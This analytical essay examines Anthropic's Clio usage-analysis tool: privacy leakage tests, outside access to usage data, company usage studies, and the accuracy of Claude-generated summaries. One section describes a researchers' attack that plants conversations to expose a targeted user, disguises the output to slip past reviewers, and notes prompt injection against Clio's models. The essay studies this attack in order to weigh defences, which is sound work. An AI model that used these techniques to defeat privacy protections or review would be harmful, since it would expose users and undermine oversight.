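*CanaryBench* (Mehta, 2026) tested larger minimums and stricter filtering on a much simpler system than Clio. Mehta generated 3,000 artificial conversations and put made-up email addresses, phone numbers and other traceable strings into many of them. When the summaries quoted users directly, these strings leaked from 50 of the 52 clusters that contained any. A minimum of 25 conversations per cluster, combined with a filter for such strings, reduced the leaks to zero and the number of published clusters from 54 to 32. But Mehta had set the filter to recognise the planted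 strings, so it was almost certain to catch them. The test is also weak evidence about Clio, which paraphrases conversations instead of quoting them.

### The dispute over planted conversations

Annamalai and colleagues reported the weakness to Anthropic and say it replied promptly. Anthropic acknowledged the general risk but questioned how feasible their attack was. It said it was considering several defences, including better filtering of sensitive details in the first summaries and the cluster descriptions, and tighter limits on who could use Clio. The researchers doubted that these would be enough without a formal guarantee, because filters miss things and an attacker can disguise the results.

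Annamalai and colleagues tested one disguise, which made the published description look like an ordinary request. In the Claude version, only about 15% of the descriptions still contained the patient's age, gender or symptoms, and the adversary named the disease almost as often as before. This matters because Anthropic also relies on staff to spot suspicious clusters, but the researchers measured the disguise by counting identifying details and did not test it on human reviewers.

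In the threat model it published with the audit in August 2026, Anthropic called planting conversations "possible, but so difficult that it is far out of proportion to the reward". It publishes the dates a study covers only afterwards, so an attacker would not know when to act or what the researchers were asking. The planted conversations would also have to be picked in a random sample, form a cluster large enough to keep, and get past both automated and human review. Anthropic also considered malicious researchers a small risk, because they never run Clio and Anthropic staff review every study design.

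In the conference version of their paper, Annamalai and colleagues replied that neither the audit nor the threat model rules out their attack. A researcher who knows a study's design, or an acquaintance of one, could plant conversations to suit it. They wrote that Anthropic had not considered this combination of inside knowledge and planted conversations, which is correct, although Anthropic had considered each part separately. The concern is more than theoretical. In the 2026 trial, Anthropic began working with its partners in February and sampled conversations from April and May, so a partner could have known its own research questions while users were still writing the messages. Anthropic's account of planted conversations describes an attacker trying to push a target into a small cluster, but it leaves out prompt injection, in which the attacker's messages give instructions to Clio's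 models.

Anthropic's argument about random sampling is stronger than its critics acknowledge. If Anthropic sampled one conversation in every thousand, an attacker would need to plant about 49,000 conversations to get 49 into the sample. Annamalai and colleagues accept that an attack might take millions, and cite Anthropic's September 2026 report on misuse as evidence that malicious actors routinely operate on that scale. But the target's conversation would still have only a one-in-a-thousand chance of being sampled, however many accounts the attacker used, so an attack on one particular person would almost certainly fail. An attacker willing to expose any of a large number of people might do better, but Annamalai and colleagues have not yet tested an attack on many people at once.

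Anthropic's planned larger minimums would help here too, even though they don't show who controls an account. With a minimum of 500, an attacker would need ten times as many accounts in the cluster. If the model that writes the description still read only 50 summaries, there would be a one-in-ten chance that the target's summary was among them.

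## Calls for usage data and the 2026 trial of outside access

Privacy researchers worry that Clio's results could reveal too much about users. Since before Clio, other researchers have complained that AI companies don't disclose enough about how people use their products.

Four months before Anthropic announced Clio, Nicholas (2024) called for usage data in *Grounding AI Policy*, written for the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American civil rights organisation. Lawmakers were drafting rules for AI without knowing which of the harms they feared were happening. Google, for example, had stopped its Gemini chatbot from answering questions about elections shortly after a study found that chatbots often answered such questions incorrectly. Without data on how people had been using Gemini for election questions, nobody outside Google could tell whether the ban protected voters from errors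 or just made it harder for them to inform themselves.

Nicholas proposed three remedies. Users could donate their own chats to researchers, though volunteers may not be typical. Companies could publish statistics, though these can turn into marketing. Companies could also open their records to researchers, which Nicholas wanted them to try in pilot programmes. This option poses the greatest threat to privacy, but a company could reduce the risk by running the researchers' queries itself. For donated chats, Nicholas warned that a company should not have final approval over what researchers publish, and that neutral third parties should help choose the researchers and projects. At the time, no major AI company was known to have shared usage data with outsiders.

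Two months later, Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024) argued in *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* that governments should help combine information about how people use AI with records of incidents and wider effects. When Anthropic announced Clio that December, it similarly said it had built the tool because people can do so many things with a language model that its uses are hard to understand or monitor. Anthropic's researchers hoped other companies would build similar tools.

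Clio met only part of the demand. Nicholas had distinguished between reports in which a company groups its chats and publishes the most popular groups, and reports in which it answers questions from outside experts. Clio's 2024 results were the first kind. Microsoft had already published similar results for its Bing chatbot, and Nicholas doubted that such general findings would help policymakers.

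### What the companies published

In February 2025 Anthropic began using Clio for a regular publication, the Economic Index, which tracks the work people bring to Claude. Axios' *Anthropic's "index" tracks AI economy* (2025) reported that the first edition started from about a million conversations over seven days and kept only those about work. Claude matched them to tasks in O*NET, a US government database of occupations, and Anthropic published the aggregate data. A later edition, based on chats from 5 to 12 February 2026, gave each task a rough dollar value using the median wage of the people who normally do it, according to PPC Land, a marketing trade site.

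Other companies have published their own studies. *Where can AI be used?* (2026) compares the early ones, including a Microsoft study of about 200,000 Copilot conversations. It suggests that Anthropic reported the finest detail, down to single tasks, while OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* grouped work into much broader activities. In *AI in the Enterprise* (2026), Microsoft studied the workplace version of Copilot inside an "eyes-off" system, which lets nobody read the raw chats. Google released ATLAS in July 2026. In *What Google's new AI study tells us*, Nordqvist (2026) called it the largest study of its kind.

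| Study | Conversations | Handling of the chats | Published results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Economic Index (February 2025) | About 1 million with Claude | Clio summarised and sorted them | Aggregate data on work tasks |
| OpenAI (September 2025) | About 1 million with ChatGPT | GPT-5 mini sorted them | Findings on broad activities |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot (May 2026) | Five samples, including 15,000 chats a day for eight days | Software sorted them in the eyes-off system | Percentages that privacy staff had approved |
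| Google, ATLAS (July 2026) | 15 million across several products | Google anonymised them | A report covering over 150 countries |

OpenAI has since started Signals, which provides regularly updated totals on ChatGPT use. Outsiders can use Anthropic's data to redo the calculations and look for patterns the company did not mention. But they cannot read the chats in any of these studies to check that the model sorted them correctly.

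Outsiders can compare the results with other evidence. David Deming, a Harvard economist who helped write OpenAI's paper, read the reports from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and found that they "agree far more than they differ". That is somewhat reassuring, though the companies use similar methods and could be making the same mistakes. Deming also co-wrote *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed a representative sample of workers instead. The paper found that measures based on chat logs tend to put too many chats into generic activities common to many occupations. The survey also showed that in most occupations and tasks, fewer than half of workers use generative AI. Chat logs can't show this because they don't include people who don't use chatbots.

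Companies also choose what to leave out. OpenAI's study excluded minors (Harvard Gazette, 2025), so it can't help answer Nicholas's questions about cheating in schools. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026), a study of stories that people write with chatbots, criticizes recent reports from two AI companies for not mentioning erotic or pornographic content at all. Even basic figures can be hard to get. The technology analyst Benedict Evans (2025) wrote that the public was "pretty much in the dark" about how many people use generative AI.

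The later critics were not satisfied by the company reports. Guo's *We still don’t know how people are really using AI* quotes Anka Reuel, a doctoral student at Stanford, as saying there is "no independent source to corroborate" reports like Anthropic's and OpenAI's. Reuel and Shayne Longpre led the AI Observatory, which pools 24,521 conversations from seven existing collections, shared with the consent of about 5,000 people. The pooled data covers 52 models, so it can show differences between products that a single company's report would miss, but it is far smaller than Anthropic's samples.

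Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt* draws on a much larger set of donated chats. In the United States, 73,852 people shared a year of their ChatGPT conversations, and the published figures cover 3.4 million conversations. Health was the largest subject, at about one conversation in ten. App development was the largest category in Clio's first study, at about the same share, but the two projects studied different chatbots and categorized subjects differently. The participants may be no more typical than other volunteers, but the researchers can choose their questions without OpenAI's approval.

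### Whether employees can publish bad news

Anthropic's societal impacts team, which built Clio, says it publishes findings that the company might prefer to hide. In *It's their job to keep AI from destroying everything*, a December 2025 profile in The Verge, Deep Ganguli described the team's job as finding "inconvenient truths" and telling the public about them. The team had nine members in a company of more than 2,000. Ganguli said that in four years the leadership had never failed to support them.

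Hayden Field, who wrote the profile, was not convinced this would last. The team's work needs Anthropic's approval, and the company was then trying to avoid a quarrel with the Trump administration, which an unwelcome report could make worse. Kunal Handa and Saffron Huang, whom Ganguli was trying to hire, had a similar worry before they joined Anthropic. They were choosing between the company and graduate school, and their main concern was that universities might give them more freedom to publish findings that made AI companies look bad.

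The best evidence of the team's openness is the Clio paper, which disclosed that Anthropic's safety filters had missed a spam network and some explicit sexual stories. Miles McCain told Field he was surprised at how open the team could be. But this was easy to admit, because Anthropic could present the problem together with its solution, and Axios covered the spam network as a success for Clio. A harder test would be publishing a finding that Anthropic could not fix, or one that drove customers away. Published papers also can't show what a company has decided not to publish, so even if the employees are entirely sincere, outsiders have to take their word for it.

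### How the trial worked

The 2026 trial let outside researchers control the questions and publish the answers. Anthropic (2026) believes this was the first time external researchers had run public, independent studies on an AI company's own usage data. Deming had worked on OpenAI's study as an outsider, but jointly with the company.

The partners were Stanford's Social and Language Technologies Lab, Oxford's Human Information Processing Lab and METR. Each wrote a research proposal and a list of questions for Claude to answer about every conversation. Anthropic's staff helped phrase the questions so that Clio could handle them, then ran them on WildChat, where the partners could compare the answers with the chats. After a last round of changes, Anthropic ran Clio on about 250,000 Claude conversations for each partner and reviewed the results. The partners then had about 60 days to analyse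 them and write a first draft.

A Stanford group studied how people divide work with Claude. It found that people delegated consequential tasks, those that affect others or are hard to undo, in over half of the conversations, most often when they wanted professional guidance on legal or financial matters. Earlier research had suggested that people keep such tasks for themselves. In nearly three-quarters of the conversations, the user set the direction and Claude assisted. Friction was common but often useful, since a failed first attempt pushed people to explain what they wanted.

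In Oxford's early results, users tended to be more positive when Claude was warm and to push back when it refused or disagreed. Patterns of absorption, frustration and enjoyment looked much like those in a separate study of ordinary web browsing.

METR is trying to measure how much time Claude Code saves. It compares the time a task took to Claude's estimate of how long it would have taken without AI. Its sample spans the release of a new model, and the preliminary results suggest that newer models save considerably more time. When Anthropic reported on the trial in August, Stanford had published its full results, but Oxford and METR were still writing theirs.

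Some early coverage was unclear about who had found what. Benzinga (2026), a financial news service, called the trial "new research from Anthropic" and described a single study of roughly 250,000 Claude.ai and Claude Code conversations. The trial consisted of three studies covering about 750,000 conversations in total, and the finding about consequential tasks came only from Stanford's study, using Claude.ai conversations. Captain Compliance's *Inside 750,000 Claude Conversations* gave the correct number and explained that the researchers had received aggregate findings, not the conversations themselves.

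### How independent the studies were

The contracts granted much of what Nicholas had asked for. Anthropic could review the work only for accuracy, users' privacy, its own confidential information, and information that would help people break its rules. The partners could publish findings inconvenient for the company. Anthropic could stretch its right to review accuracy to cover unwelcome conclusions, but it says it requested corrections only to descriptions of Clio's method.

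Anthropic had more influence over the earlier stages. It picked groups that had expertise it lacked, but also ones it already knew and trusted to tolerate a rough first attempt. That is understandable in a pilot, though a group that hopes to be invited back has a reason to be tactful. Nicholas's neutral third parties would have helped here. Anthropic has since posted a form where other researchers can register interest.

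Anthropic also paid for the Clio runs, though this probably mattered less than its providing the data, which the partners could not have got elsewhere. At the rate the Clio team estimated in 2024, grouping 250,000 conversations by one question would cost about $120. A university could afford this even if a long list of questions and newer models multiplied the cost many times.

Anthropic's societal impacts team made the final decision on what data to share. The company presents this as a way to protect the research, and the team was probably more inclined to openness than, say, the legal department would have been. But Field had questioned whether these same employees were free to publish.

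They withheld or edited a small part of the results:

| Partner | Clusters removed or redacted | Share of conversations affected |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford | 1.9% | 4.28% |
| Oxford | 3.33% | 3.85% |
| METR | 1.8% | 2.96% |

Oxford's figures omit one question, which Anthropic dropped because of a suspected fault in its wording. The company shared most of the clusters that showed people breaking its rules. It held back those describing how users got around its safeguards, and told the partners each time what it had changed and why. Publishing instructions for evading the safeguards would be irresponsible, but these clusters record where Anthropic's protections failed, and the public has to trust the company's account of them.

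Anthropic has released the exact outputs that the partners received, so anyone can reanalyse them. This is better than a report that contains only the company's conclusions. The early findings are weak evidence of whether the partners are as free as promised, because none of them is very embarrassing to Anthropic.

METR's study overlaps with Anthropic's own research on Claude Code, for which Anthropic analysed about 400,000 sessions, so an outside group could reach a different conclusion from similar data. If the two studies agree, that will be weaker confirmation than it might seem, because both rely on Claude's judgments and Anthropic put the two teams in touch.

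### How accurate the results are

However free the partners were, they depended on Claude to read the conversations, and Anthropic warns that Claude's answers are sensitive to how a question is worded. In Stanford's finding on consequential tasks, the share of "over half" could change a great deal with a slightly different definition. Claude might well count the bicycle shop owner's reply to a bad review as consequential, because it is public and affects a customer, but it probably wouldn't if the question had asked about serious legal or financial effects.

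Claude also tends to find whatever a question assumes is there. If it is asked to criticise its own behaviour in every conversation, it will find something to criticise in each one, however trivial. In a hypothetical example from Anthropic, Claude is asked about users' attitudes to running and infers that someone who requested book recommendations prefers to sit still and therefore dislikes running. Anthropic advises researchers to allow an answer such as "nothing notable", or to use a separate filter first to find the conversations with a problem.

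The cluster descriptions can then make matters sound worse, because Clio's instructions tell Claude to slightly prefer descriptions that clearly identify harmful behaviour. This helps catch abuse, but a correct answer without caveats may be labelled "overconfidence", and agreement with a user "uncritical sycophancy". A cluster's title may also reflect its most worrying chats more than its typical ones. Anthropic therefore tells researchers not to use these clusters to claim that a harm is common.

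Cluster sizes are unreliable for other reasons too. Two runs on the same data will group it differently, and small clusters that Clio merges may have little in common. Clio puts each conversation in only one cluster, although Anthropic estimates that about 10% of Claude.ai conversations cover several topics. Anthropic recommends fixed categories for counting instead.

Clio's 94% score in the 2024 test does not settle this, because the test covered only topics. Anthropic says the original paper did not validate questions about Claude's behaviour or users' emotions, and Oxford's study depends on both. Claude also judged its own behaviour and the user's emotions from the same transcript. If a friendly exchange leads it to rate itself as warm and the user as positive, the two ratings will be correlated even if Claude's warmth has no effect on the user.

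METR checked Claude's time estimates against known completion times from an earlier study of developers and found that they were correlated. But a correlation doesn't show that the estimates are the right size. If a task takes two hours without AI and one hour with it, but Claude estimates four hours without it, the speedup looks fourfold instead of twofold. Doubling every estimate would leave the correlation unchanged. Comparisons between models would still hold despite this error, as long as people gave the newer model the same kinds of task.

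Anthropic's researchers deal with bad questions by rewording them over several weeks. The partners couldn't, because every new set of results would have needed another privacy review. They could rehearse only on WildChat, and some questions that worked well there produced misleading categories on Claude's traffic. Even the public collections are easy to tell apart. In *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling* (2026), a simple classifier that could not see the chatbot's replies distinguished WildChat conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M conversations 85% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

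Anthropic dropped Oxford's faulty question because its staff strongly suspected that the descriptions were misleading. An error that produced believable descriptions would be much harder to notice, because nobody reads the chats they describe. Anthropic says it is looking for better ways to develop questions in advance. One way would be to test them on Claude conversations that users have agreed to let researchers read, and the Rutgers panel suggests that plenty of people would be willing.
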